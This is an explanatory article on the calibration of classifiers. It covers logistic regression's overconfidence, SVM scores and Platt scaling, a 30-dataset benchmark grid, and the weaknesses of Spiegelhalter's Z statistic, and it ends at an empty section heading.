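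### Overconfidence, penalties and misspecification

Logistic regression is overconfident even when its formula is exactly right, despite its reputation for good calibration. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for models trained without a penalty on the weights, on data that follow a logistic model with normally distributed features. The proof assumes that the number of cases, n, and the number of features, d, grow together in a fixed ratio. When the model predicts a probability p above 0.5, the true frequency is lower than p by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. By symmetry, the true frequency is higher than p when p is below 0.5.

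This happens because the fitted weights contain noise. Among cases with a predicted log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, part of the score reflects chance features of the training sample, so the true log-odds average a little below 2. They also vary from case to case. Because the logistic curve flattens above 0.5, a one-unit drop in log-odds lowers the probability more than a one-unit rise increases it. Both effects pull the true frequency below 0.88.

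In simulations with 100 features and a ratio of features to training examples (d/n) between 0.01 and 0.25, Bai and colleagues found that logistic regression was overconfident at every ratio, and more so as d/n increased. Their theoretical curve almost coincided with the simulated one. They also trained logistic regression on 25,000 images from the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident both on the real labels and on labels that a logistic model had generated.

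Overconfidence varies widely between applications. A bank with 20 features and 20,000 loans has a d/n of 0.001, so overconfidence is negligible. A hospital with 50 features and 500 patients has a d/n of 0.1, and adding every pairwise product would give it more than twice as many features as patients. Once there are more features than cases, the model can usually separate the training classes perfectly, so the likelihood has no maximum and the weights grow without limit. The predictions are then close to 0 or 1 even when the outcomes are uncertain.

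Overconfidence is compatible with balance, so a check of the average prediction alone would miss it.

The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights, which practitioners call regularisation. A penalty proportional to the squared weights changes the training equations to

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ = λwⱼ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Balance within groups no longer holds. If smokers have a positive weight, their predictions now add up to slightly less than the number of positives among them. The overall average stays correct as long as the penalty leaves out the intercept, which is the usual practice. As λ increases, the predictions move towards the base rate, and in the limit only the intercept is left, which is the class-prior model.

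A moderate penalty can reduce overconfidence, as Bai and colleagues point out, but the best strength for calibration may differ from the best strength for accuracy. The penalty can also make a model underconfident. *Comparison of Calibration of Classifiers*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, trains four models on 100 cases with 20 features, of which two are informative and two more are combinations of those. On 99,900 test cases, a logistic regression with a tuned penalty came closest to perfect calibration, but its predictions were slightly too close to 0.5. The documentation adds that all four models are poorly calibrated on some random versions of the data.

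More data does not fix misspecification, where the formula cannot represent the true pattern. Log-loss, which logistic regression minimises, is strictly proper, but logistic regression can reach the true probabilities only if the true log-odds are a weighted sum of its features. The readmission and transplant examples both break this condition, but a calibration check would find a fault only in the readmission model, because the transplant model is calibrated.

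### Why SVM scores are not probabilities

An SVM also computes a weighted sum of features, f = w·x + b, but it uses the sum differently. Cases with a positive f go into one class and cases with a negative f into the other. The margin is the strip around the boundary between f = −1 and f = +1, and its width is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. (With a kernel, an SVM does the same in a transformed space, which allows a curved boundary.) Training looks for a wide margin with few cases inside it or on the wrong side, by minimising

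½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − sᵢfᵢ)

where sᵢ is +1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, and C sets how much violations of the margin matter. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. A positive case with a score of 3 costs nothing, one with 0.4 costs 0.6, and one with −2 costs 3. A case beyond the margin on its own side has no influence on the result, and removing it from the training data would leave the boundary where it is.

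The scores have no upper or lower limit, so they are not probabilities as they stand. Rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because the hinge loss does not reward an accurate statement of how likely an event is. Suppose the true probability of the event is q. For a score between −1 and +1, the expected hinge loss is

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2q)f

This is a straight line in f, so the best score is +1 if q is above 0.5 and −1 if q is below 0.5. Events with probabilities of 51% and 99% therefore have the same ideal score. For logistic regression, their ideal scores would be 0.04 and 4.6. The same calculation for the Brier score gave p = q as the best forecast.

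A trained SVM's scores do vary, because a weighted sum of continuous features cannot jump from −1 to +1 at the boundary. Cases far from the boundary also tend to be clearer than those near it, so the scores contain some information about probability. But on some data the hinge loss discards much of this information. Among the 1,000 patients with age and scan results described earlier, the highest risk for any combination of the two features is 0.46, so a score of −1 minimizes the expected hinge loss for every combination. An SVM trained on both features therefore gives all 1,000 patients a score of −1, for any C and any kernel. Its AUC is 0.5, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression on the same data.

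Data with continuous features and a few high-risk cases would give a less extreme result. A simple repair is to count each positive case more heavily in training. If each positive patient counts four times, the critical probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With an ordinary value of C, the SVM then gives +1 to patients with abnormal scans and −1 to the rest. This is the same grouping as Model B, with an AUC of 0.781.

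### How Platt scaling converts the scores

Platt (1999) proposed the standard conversion. He observed that standard SVMs provide no calibrated probabilities, and that training a kernel classifier directly for likelihood would lose the SVM's economy, since the result would depend on many more of the training cases. Instead he trained an ordinary SVM and then fitted a curve to its scores:

p = 1/(1 + e^(Af + B))

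This is a logistic regression with a single feature, the score f. A is normally negative, so a higher score means a higher probability. Instead of 1 and 0, the fit uses a target t of (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive cases and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This discourages extreme probabilities on small samples.

Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, corrected an error in Platt's published pseudocode and replaced his fitting procedure with one that provably converges. They also set out the conditions that A and B satisfy at the optimum:

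Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Σ fᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

These are the same equations as for logistic regression. The upper one is the balance property, so the average predicted probability equals the average target, which is almost exactly the base rate. For 200 positives among 1,000 cases, the targets average 0.20001 and the base rate is 0.2.

The lower equation determines the slope. If positives and negatives have the same average score, a flat curve with A = 0 satisfies both equations, and every case receives the base rate. Lin and colleagues' procedure starts from a flat curve, at 201/1,002 = 0.2006 in this example, and moves away from it only if the scores help to predict the outcome. For the SVM that gave every patient the score −1, Platt scaling therefore produces a probability of 0.2 for everyone, which makes the SVM identical to the class-prior model. The SVM that weighted positive cases more heavily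 would get probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.38, like Model B after recalibration.

A noisy score has much the same effect as a constant one. If the scores f of each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance v, and the class averages are m₁ and m₀, the true log-odds are a straight line in f with slope (m₁ − m₀)/v, which is −A in Platt's formula. As the score becomes less informative, the averages move closer together relative to the variance, and Platt's sigmoid flattens. Platt scaling therefore turns weak scores into probabilities near the base rate, as it should, which gives good calibration with low resolution.

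Logistic regression already satisfies both equations on its training cases, with z in place of f. The second equation follows from multiplying each feature's equation by its weight and adding the results. Fitting Platt scaling without softened targets to the same cases would therefore change nothing. On new cases, the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues describe would appear as a calibration curve with a slope below 1.

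Platt scaling can only correct distortions with a logistic shape. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide notes that it works best when the scores of both classes have equal variance, which is often untrue when one class is rare. Isotonic regression is more flexible and, according to the guide, does as well or better with more than about 1,000 cases, but it overfits more easily on small samples.

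### What people mean by a calibrated SVM

When someone reports that an SVM is well calibrated, they almost always mean an SVM with a recalibration step. Without that step, its scores are not well calibrated. In scikit-learn's comparison of four models, the developers rescaled a linear SVM's scores so that the lowest training score became 0 and the highest became 1. The rescaled scores were clearly underconfident. Cases scored above 0.5 were positive more often than predicted, and cases scored below 0.5 were positive less often than predicted.

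Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana described this S-shaped pattern in 2005, in an influential comparison of learning algorithms that the scikit-learn guide still cites for it. They attributed the pattern to maximum-margin methods in general, which focus on the difficult cases near the boundary. Some of their other conclusions have not held up. Manokhin notes that they considered small neural networks inherently well calibrated, but that Johansson and Gabrielsson found in 2019, on 25 binary tasks, that such networks are often poorly calibrated. The 2005 comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but its point about raw SVM scores still holds and follows from the hinge loss.

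The conversion is easy to overlook because software has long hidden it. For years, scikit-learn users could set `probability=True` on its main SVM class, `SVC`, and get probabilities as if the SVM had produced them directly. With this setting, the library split the training data into five parts, scored each part with an SVM trained on the other four, and fitted Platt's curve to these held-out scores. It then trained a final SVM on all the data and applied the curve to its scores. The held-out scores are needed because an SVM separates its own training cases better than new ones, so a curve fitted to training scores would be too steep.

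scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* release notes, from June 2026, deprecate this option, because it is not safe to run in parallel threads, and announce its removal in version 1.11. Users should instead wrap the SVM in a separate recalibration class, `CalibratedClassifierCV`, with the setting `ensemble=False`. This follows the same steps as before, as the scikit-learn reference page for the class confirms, so the probabilities still come from an SVM followed by Platt scaling. The default setting, `ensemble=True`, works differently. It keeps every SVM from the cross-validation together with its own curve and averages their probabilities.

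With `ensemble=False`, the curve is fitted to held-out scores from five SVMs, each trained on 80% of the data, but the predictions come from a sixth SVM trained on all the data. Balance is therefore exact for the held-out scores but only approximate for the final model.

In Manokhin's comparison of classifiers' probabilities before any added recalibration, only the class-prior model ranks better than the SVM for calibration. But an SVM doesn't output probabilities directly, so its rank already reflects a step that converts its scores to probabilities, which the other classifiers may not have had.

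## What have benchmark studies found about these classifiers?

Most of the direct evidence comes from one experiment. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) trained 21 classifiers on 30 datasets and measured each one's calibration and discrimination on held-out cases. Manokhin then used their results to sort the classifiers into four groups, one of which contains logistic regression, the SVM and the class-prior model.

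### The experiment on 30 datasets

The datasets are the binary tasks in TabArena-v0.1, a collection of tables with one row per case and one column per feature. Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in *TabArena*, as a benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date. The tasks have about 500 to 50,000 cases and come from fields such as healthcare, finance and marketing.

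The 21 classifiers cover most of what people use on tabular data. Some are simple and old, such as logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases. Others combine many decision trees. A random forest averages separately grown trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM are popular gradient boosting libraries. The newest are neural networks, including TabPFN and TabICL, which their developers trained in advance on many artificial tables.

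Manokhin and Grønhaug divided each dataset into five parts, or folds, with the same base rate. They trained each classifier on four folds and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold had been the test set once. This gave 150 pairs of dataset and test fold. On each pair, they ranked the classifiers from 1 (best) to 21 (worst) on every measure, then averaged the ranks across pairs. An average rank minus 1 is the average number of classifiers that did better. They ran the classifiers mostly with default settings, without tuning and with little data preparation, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

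### Where the classifiers fall

Manokhin's grid sorts classifiers by their average rank on AUC, which measures discrimination, and on |Z|, which measures calibration. |Z| is the absolute value of David Spiegelhalter's statistic, which compares a model's Brier score with the score expected if its probabilities were correct. The boundary on each axis is the median average rank, 10.44 for AUC and 10.98 for |Z|. The layout follows a chart that business consultants use to sort a company's products, and each cell has an animal's name.

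| | Good calibration | Poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| High discrimination | "Eagle": TabICL, CatBoost, TabPFN, explainable boosting machine, gradient boosting classifier, random forest | "Bull": histogram gradient boosting, LightGBM, ModernNCA, XGBoost, TabM |
| Low discrimination | "Sloth": linear discriminant analysis, TabTransformer, logistic regression, SVM, class-prior model | "Mole": ExtraTrees, RealMLP, naive Bayes, multilayer perceptron, k-nearest neighbours |

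These are the average ranks of the classifiers that matter most here. Lower is better in both columns.

| Classifier | AUC rank | \|Z\| rank |
|---|---|---|
| Class-prior model | 20.53 | 2.07 |
| SVM | 16.67 | 3.93 |
| Logistic regression | 15.34 | 7.86 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 12.15 | 9.69 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 5.39 | 6.39 |
| CatBoost | 4.36 | 7.93 |
| XGBoost | 9.07 | 16.65 |

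The SVM has the second-best |Z| rank of the 21 classifiers but the third-worst AUC rank, ahead of only k-nearest neighbours and the class-prior model. On an average pair, between 15 and 16 of the other 20 classifiers had a higher AUC than the SVM, and between 14 and 15 had a higher AUC than logistic regression. Even naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, has a slightly better AUC rank (15.10) than logistic regression, though its |Z| rank is the worst in the study.

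Logistic regression's calibration is less impressive than its place in the grid suggests. Its |Z| rank of 7.86 is nearly the same as CatBoost's 7.93, so choosing it over CatBoost would have sacrificed a lot of discrimination for almost no gain in calibration. The SVM has a clear lead in |Z| rank, but the class-prior model has a larger one.

There is no general trade-off between discrimination and calibration. Across all 21 classifiers, the rank correlation between the AUC ranks and the |Z| ranks is only about 0.15. It rises to about 0.68 without the class-prior model, the SVM and logistic regression, so among the other 18, the classifiers that discriminate better also tend to be better calibrated. Removing the three points that fit worst would raise almost any correlation, so the second figure only describes how unusual these three are.

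The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a useful comparison because its structure is so close to logistic regression's. Both add up one contribution for each feature and pass the total through the logistic curve, but an EBM learns a flexible curve for each feature instead of a single weight, and it can add terms for some pairs of features. It ranks better than logistic regression on both axes, which fits the explanation that logistic regression loses resolution when the data contain curves and interactions that the modeller has left out. The study's light data preparation may also have contributed, since flexible curves work better with awkwardly coded features.

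Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has an AUC rank more than three places better than logistic regression's, which is harder to explain. LDA models the features of each class with a normal distribution, and when the two distributions have the same spread and correlations, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression. Two models with the same formula normally rank the cases similarly on a large dataset, so I expect part of logistic regression's poor AUC rank to come from how the study trained it.

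The class-prior model's AUC is always 0.5. Its average rank would be 21 if every other classifier had a higher AUC on every pair. Its actual average rank is 20.53, so roughly 70 of the other classifiers' 3,000 results were no better than 0.5.

XGBoost has the opposite profile to the SVM, with fairly good discrimination and poor calibration. Its |Z| averaged 8.70 and exceeded 1.96, the usual threshold for rejecting perfect calibration at the 5% level, on 96.7% of pairs. CatBoost's |Z| averaged 1.88 and exceeded the threshold on 40% of pairs. A perfectly calibrated model would exceed it on about 5%, so "good calibration" in the grid means better than the median classifier, which is still well short of perfect.

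### How firm the placements are

A boundary at the median depends on which classifiers are in the study. Manokhin therefore tried a fixed boundary, counting a classifier as well calibrated if its average |Z| was at most 1.96. Only random forest changed cells, and logistic regression, LDA and the SVM still counted as well calibrated.

A different weakness of the AUC axis is that AUC and resolution don't always rank classifiers in the same order. Manokhin repeated the analysis using ranks on resolution instead of AUC. The two sets of ranks had a correlation of 0.948, and 19 of the 21 classifiers stayed in the same cell. The other two, TabM and ExtraTrees, are both close to the AUC boundary and swapped cells. So logistic regression and the SVM have low resolution, the term of the Brier score that measures discrimination, as well as low AUC.

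Manokhin also gives bootstrap intervals, which estimate how much the average ranks would vary across repeated samples of the results. The widest is 0.8 of a rank either way. That is small beside the five or six ranks separating logistic regression and the SVM from the AUC boundary, but much larger than the 0.07 gap between logistic regression and CatBoost on |Z|.

A classifier's cell can change from one dataset to another. When Manokhin drew the grid separately for each of the 30 datasets, CatBoost stayed in its overall cell on 28 and XGBoost on 21. LDA had good calibration and low discrimination on only 13, so its overall label is wrong for most datasets. Manokhin gives no such count for logistic regression or the SVM, but both are further from the AUC boundary than LDA, so they probably change cells less often.

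Manokhin and Grønhaug also ranked the classifiers on the estimated calibration index, which sorts predictions into bins and compares each bin's average prediction with its event frequency. The class-prior model again came first, with an average rank of 3.16. They name the EBM, CatBoost, TabICL and TabPFN as the others at the top, with the gradient boosting classifier close behind. The SVM, which comes second on |Z|, is not on that list.

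Ranks also leave out the size of the differences. A classifier that trails ten others by 0.001 in AUC gets the same rank as one that trails them by 0.1. Five of the 21 classifiers are versions of gradient boosting, so a small but consistent deficit against that one method can lower a classifier's rank by five places. The grid puts logistic regression in the same cell as a model that ignores the features, and we can't tell from the ranks alone how close the two are.

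### Are their Brier scores respectable?

Manokhin writes that logistic regression and the SVM have "respectable" Brier scores because their small calibration error hides their lack of resolution. This claim matters most for model selection, but neither paper supports it with a number in its text. Manokhin gives no Brier score for either classifier. Manokhin and Grønhaug state average Brier ranks for TabICL (2.99) and CatBoost (3.99), show the rest in a chart, and provide the underlying results in public logs. Neither paper's text directly compares the two classifiers with the class-prior model.

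The average Brier ranks of the EBM and TabPFN are within one of CatBoost's, followed by a gap of 2.68 before the next classifier. Logistic regression and the SVM are not among these top four, so neither can have an average Brier rank better than about 6.7.

The formula for the Brier score implies that a model with a reliability term close to zero should do at least about as well as the class-prior model, with an advantage equal to its resolution. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that the multilayer perceptron, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours tended to have a worse log-loss than the class-prior model, with similar results for the Brier score. An SVM could therefore rank above all three by predicting probabilities close to the base rate. "Respectable" is a plausible description in that sense, but it would be a low standard.

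### Evidence from other benchmarks

Few researchers publish the figures needed to judge these classifiers' calibration and resolution. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey the measures in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUC was the most common at the third. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

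*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. It includes logistic regression on 104 binary tabular datasets, but for the 30 TabArena tasks it uses only 11 highly rated neural networks and pre-trained models. Neither set includes an SVM. *CalArena* also lists SVMs alongside boosted trees as models with well-documented miscalibration, whereas the SVM comes second on |Z| in Manokhin's ranking. The difference probably comes from the step that converts SVM scores to probabilities.

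Prati and Johari independently tested logistic regression, measuring reliability and resolution directly. Their Yeast dataset has 103 measurements for each of 2,417 genes and records which of 14 functional classes each gene belongs to. They trained a separate binary classifier for each class on 70% of the genes and tested it on the rest. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so differences in scale cannot explain a poor result for logistic regression.

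The table gives their averages over the 14 classes, with the two terms estimated by isotonic regression. The last column is resolution minus reliability, which is how much lower the model's Brier score is than that of a constant forecast at the base rate.

| Classifier | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Improvement on a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0053 | 0.0255 | 0.0202 |
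| Random forest | 0.0067 | 0.0317 | 0.0250 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.0063 | 0.0293 | 0.0230 |
| Neural network | 0.0081 | 0.0295 | 0.0214 |
| Neural network with Platt scaling | 0.0056 | 0.0297 | 0.0241 |

Logistic regression has the lowest calibration error and the lowest resolution of the five models, as Manokhin's grid would predict, but it also has the worst Brier score. Better calibration improves its score by 0.0014 relative to random forest, but lower resolution worsens it by 0.0062. Choosing among these models by total Brier score would not have been misleading, since it would have ruled out logistic regression.

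Logistic regression has about 80% of random forest's resolution on these data, while the class-prior model has zero. A grid based on ranks would still put logistic regression in the low-discrimination half, because ranks don't reflect the size of the gap.

The result also depends somewhat on how one estimates resolution. Gradient-boosted trees had higher resolution than logistic regression on 13 of the 14 classes with ten equal bins, but on only 10 with isotonic regression. Random forest had higher resolution than logistic regression on 13 classes with both methods.

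Prati and Johari found something closer to the pattern Manokhin describes on Emotions, a smaller dataset of 593 music clips with 72 features and six possible moods. Of the five classifiers, logistic regression had the lowest average AUC, and gradient-boosted trees came third. The boosted trees came last on the Brier score, so logistic regression ranked above them on that measure despite separating the clips less well.

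Logistic regression's predictions on Emotions also needed little correction. Prati and Johari raised every predicted probability to a power, which changes the values but not their order, and looked for the power that gave the best Brier score. That power, 0.93, lowered the score only from 0.1416 to 0.1413. However, each dataset had only one split into training and test cases, and the classifiers' scores on Emotions were close, so their exact order could easily change with another split.

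These experiments did not include an SVM, so the claim that a converted SVM combines excellent calibration with very weak discrimination rests mainly on Manokhin and Grønhaug's data.

### Clinical data

In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning methods for predicting clinical outcomes. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no average difference in discrimination, measured by AUC. Machine learning did better in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, where flawed validation could have favoured it. Most of the studies did not examine calibration.

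That review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates TabPFN and TabICL, and the machine learning methods it covered were mostly single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and SVMs. But its conclusion is still influential. *AI-Derived Reproductive Phenotypes and Explainable ML for Concurrent Early Multimorbidity* (2026), a study of illness among women in the United States, uses logistic regression as its reference model alongside gradient-boosted trees. The stated reason is that logistic regression is consistently well calibrated and remains competitive in clinical comparisons with a low risk of bias.

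The clinical findings and the TabArena results need not contradict each other, because the data differ. The median study in the 2019 review had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. With so few cases, it is hard to fit a flexible model that separates real interactions from chance patterns, so logistic regression loses less by leaving interactions out. Medical statisticians also tend to choose and code their predictors by hand, which supplies some of the structure that logistic regression cannot find. TabArena's curators left out very small datasets, a decision that Manokhin and Grønhaug criticise. The two researchers also did almost no feature preparation.

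Manokhin plans to repeat the comparison on 108 datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases. That would test the grid on datasets about as large as those in many clinical studies, where logistic regression is most likely to move out of the low-discrimination half.

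## How much of the benchmark result comes from the way it was measured?

Manokhin's grid has one axis for calibration and one for discrimination, and the study's design affects both measurements. The calibration statistic, |Z|, favours predictions close to the base rate. The AUC ranks used for discrimination come from classifiers trained with default settings on barely prepared data, which probably hurts logistic regression and the SVM more than most of the others.

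### Spiegelhalter's Z

Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, introduced the statistic for checking probabilities in medicine. The derivation starts from an identity for a single case with prediction p and outcome y:

(y − p)² = (y − p)(1 − 2p) + p(1 − p)

Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and both sides come to y − 2py + p². Averaging over N cases gives

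Brier = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If the model is calibrated, a share p of the cases with prediction p is positive. The differences yᵢ − pᵢ then average to zero at each value of p, and so does the left-hand sum. The remaining term, the average of p(1 − p), is the Brier score expected from a calibrated model with these predictions. The left-hand sum is the actual Brier score minus this expected score.

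The excess will rarely be exactly zero, even for a calibrated model, because outcomes vary by chance. Each outcome has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so if the cases are independent, dividing the sum by its standard deviation gives

Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √[Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

For a calibrated model and a large N, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, hence the threshold of 1.96. Model B, which predicted 0.02 for one half of 1,000 cases and 0.63 for the other, has an excess of 0.0325 and a Z of 7.9.

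This split is easy to confuse with Murphy's decomposition, but they are different. Manokhin credits the formula with reliability, resolution and uncertainty to both Murphy and Spiegelhalter, and Manokhin and Grønhaug call the average of p(1 − p) a sharpness or resolution term. But that average is computed without the outcomes, so it cannot measure how well a model separates positive from negative cases. The table compares the two splits for the models used earlier and for a coin toss that predicts 0 or 1, all on data with a base rate of 0.2.

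| Model | Excess | Expected score | Reliability | Uncertainty − resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-prior model | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model A | 0 | 0.1575 | 0 | 0.1575 | 0.1575 |
| Model B | 0.0325 | 0.1264 | 0.0313 | 0.1276 | 0.1589 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The two splits agree for a calibrated model but differ widely for the coin toss. The coin toss has an expected score of zero, the best possible value, because its predictions are all 0 or 1, but its resolution is also zero because those predictions carry no information.

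Unlike the reliability term, the excess can be negative. This happens when a model's predictions are too cautious and its Brier score is better than they imply. Manokhin ranks classifiers by the absolute value, which treats errors in both directions alike.

He chose Z mainly because it needs no bins. Measures that group predictions into intervals can change a lot with the number and position of the intervals. People who validate banks' credit ratings use the test for a similar reason. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* explains that the test avoids averaging the default probabilities of borrowers with the same rating, though it assumes that defaults are independent.

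### Why near-constant predictions get a low |Z|

If a model predicts the same p for every case, the factor (1 − 2p) cancels and

|Z| = √N × |ȳ − p| / √[p(1 − p)]

where ȳ is the share of positives in the test set. (At p = 0.5 the original formula is 0/0.) Only the gap between the prediction and the test set's base rate matters here.

Manokhin and Grønhaug stratified their folds, so each test fold has almost the same base rate as its training data. With 200 positives among 1,000 cases, every test fold has 40 positives among 200. The class-prior model predicts the training base rate, 0.2, so its |Z| is exactly zero. With 203 positives, a fold containing 41 of them gives a |Z| of 0.09. The class-prior model's excellent |Z| rank therefore comes mostly from the way the study split the data.

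A model that predicted every case's true probability would do worse. Its Z would follow the standard normal distribution on test cases drawn at random, without stratification, so its |Z| would average √(2/π), or about 0.8, and fall below 0.09 only 7% of the time.

Stratification lowers |Z| for other models too, most of all for those whose predictions vary least. The table shows the average |Z| of four perfectly calibrated forecasts for the patients whose disease risk depends on age and scan result. The averages are for large test sets, first with patients drawn at random and then with exactly 20% positives in every test set.

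| Forecast | Resolution | Average \|Z\|, random test sets | Average \|Z\|, exactly 20% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-prior model | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Model B, recalibrated | 0.0324 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| True probabilities | 0.0358 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A sound measure of calibration would score these forecasts equally, as |Z| does on random test sets. On stratified test sets, |Z| ranks them in the reverse order of their resolution. Stratifying fixes the number of positives, which removes the chance variation in the base rate. That variation is the only source of error for a constant prediction and nearly the only one for Model A, whose predictions of 0.15 and 0.25 are close together.

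Manokhin and Grønhaug criticise two binned measures, the expected calibration error and the estimated calibration index, because a model can optimise them by always predicting the class frequencies. Z has the same problem, since the class-prior model gets a better |Z| than the true probabilities do. Z therefore can't measure whether a model has found the true probability for each individual case, although they present it as doing so.

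Predictions that stay close to the base rate would also give the SVM a very good |Z| rank and a very poor AUC rank. Neither paper's text reports how widely the SVM's predictions vary, but Manokhin states that the raw predictions are public, so anyone could check.

The study also uses Z to rank 21 models, although it is a statistic for testing one. A model with a |Z| of 0.1 ranks above one with 0.8, even though neither value is evidence of miscalibration. Among classifiers that are close to calibrated, much of the difference in rank on any one fold must therefore be due to chance. *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls a related check, whether forecasts match the overall event frequency, a minimal "sanity check" that forecasters of very different quality can pass.

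### Errors that cancel

Z can also be zero for a model that is clearly miscalibrated, because the factor (1 − 2p) changes sign at 0.5. Take two equal groups of cases. The model predicts 0.3 for one and 0.7 for the other, and the event rates are 0.2 and 0.6. Both predictions are too high by 0.1. The groups contribute

(0.2 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.6) = −0.04

(0.6 − 0.7) × (1 − 1.4) = +0.04

and the sum is zero, however many cases there are. The reliability term is 0.01, and the model's average prediction is 0.5 when the base rate is 0.4.

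In this example, Z misses a mismatch between the average prediction and the base rate. This conflicts with Manokhin's description of Z, which is that it mainly tests for this kind of error, called calibration in the large, and can miss errors in the slope or shape of the calibration curve. Z can also detect a slope error that a check of the average would miss. If a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8 for two equal groups with event rates of 0.3 and 0.7, its average prediction equals the base rate, but Z is 7.9 on 1,000 cases.

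His description fits better when the event is rare. If every prediction is below 0.5, all the factors are positive, so the errors cannot cancel when the predictions are all too high or all too low. Slope errors can still cancel, as when the predictions are 0.1 and 0.3 and the event rates are 0.05 and 0.4. Those predictions are too close together, but Z is again zero. So the kind of error that Z detects depends on where the predictions lie, which may differ among the 30 datasets.

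The manual for Stata's *brier* command has a small real example of the same weakness, a local pundit's forecasts for 20 basketball games. The forecasts averaged 0.48, but the team won 65% of the games, a gap of 17 percentage points. Z was only −0.63, while comparing the 13 wins directly with the 9.57 expected from the forecasts gives a test statistic of about 1.69. Neither figure reaches 1.96, which is unsurprising with 20 games, but Z was a much weaker sign of the gap.

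Other comparisons suggest that Spiegelhalter's Z is not a very sensitive test. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), when researchers deliberately spoiled a classifier's calibration, Z gave less significant results than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed counts in groups of cases. In a master's thesis on checking the fit of logistic regression models, Ebrahim (2026) compared about 30 tests on simulated data, including cases where the model left out a variable or an interaction. Z is not among the five he singles out for high power.

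In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) attribute the weakness to the Brier score. Because the Brier score is a global measure, Z is too, and it cannot show where on the probability scale the errors lie. They propose a version of the score that gives more weight to the range of probabilities where doctors make decisions.

Prati and Johari also found that logistic regression was well calibrated when they measured the reliability term directly, so that result does not come only from the way the benchmark measured it. The SVM's calibration has no such independent support.

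### What the data preparation does to an SVM

Manokhin and Grønhaug prepared the data the same way for every classifier because they wanted to measure each model's out-of-the-box performance. They replaced each category with an integer, treated missing categories as a separate category, and set missing or unreadable numerical values to 0.

For an SVM, the most harmful omission is scaling. An SVM with the popular radial basis function kernel judges how similar two cases are by the distance between them:

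similarity = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The distance adds up squared differences over all features, so a feature with a large numerical range dominates. Say the features are age, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and income, with a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 30,000. By default, scikit-learn's `SVC` sets γ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of all the values in the table, which is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ here. Two people with the same income, one aged 25 and the other 65, then have a similarity of 0.9999993, almost the maximum of 1. Two people of the same age whose incomes differ by 30,000 have a similarity of 0.66.

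Standardising each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 lowers the similarity of the 25-year-old and the 65-year-old to 0.03, and the similarity for the income gap becomes 0.61. If the outcome depends on age and not on income, the SVM can learn it from the standardised data but can learn almost nothing from the raw data.

We can only infer whether this happened in the study, because the paper names neither the SVM's kernel nor the source of its probabilities and refers readers to its public repository for implementation details. It does state a preference for implementations from scikit-learn and a few other libraries. If the SVM was `SVC` with default settings, it had the kernel described above.

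The SVM probably had the built-in Platt scaling that scikit-learn applies when a user asks `SVC` for probabilities. Raw SVM scores have an S-shaped distortion, which fits badly with the SVM's second-best |Z| rank of 21. Manokhin describes the grid as based on raw, uncalibrated probabilities, but the SVM's would then already have been Platt-scaled.

If both inferences are right, they explain the SVM's place in the grid. Unscaled features give weak scores, which Platt scaling turns into probabilities near the base rate. On stratified folds, such probabilities get a very low |Z|. The same SVM on standardised data could have a much better AUC, and perhaps a worse |Z| rank.

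### What it does to logistic regression

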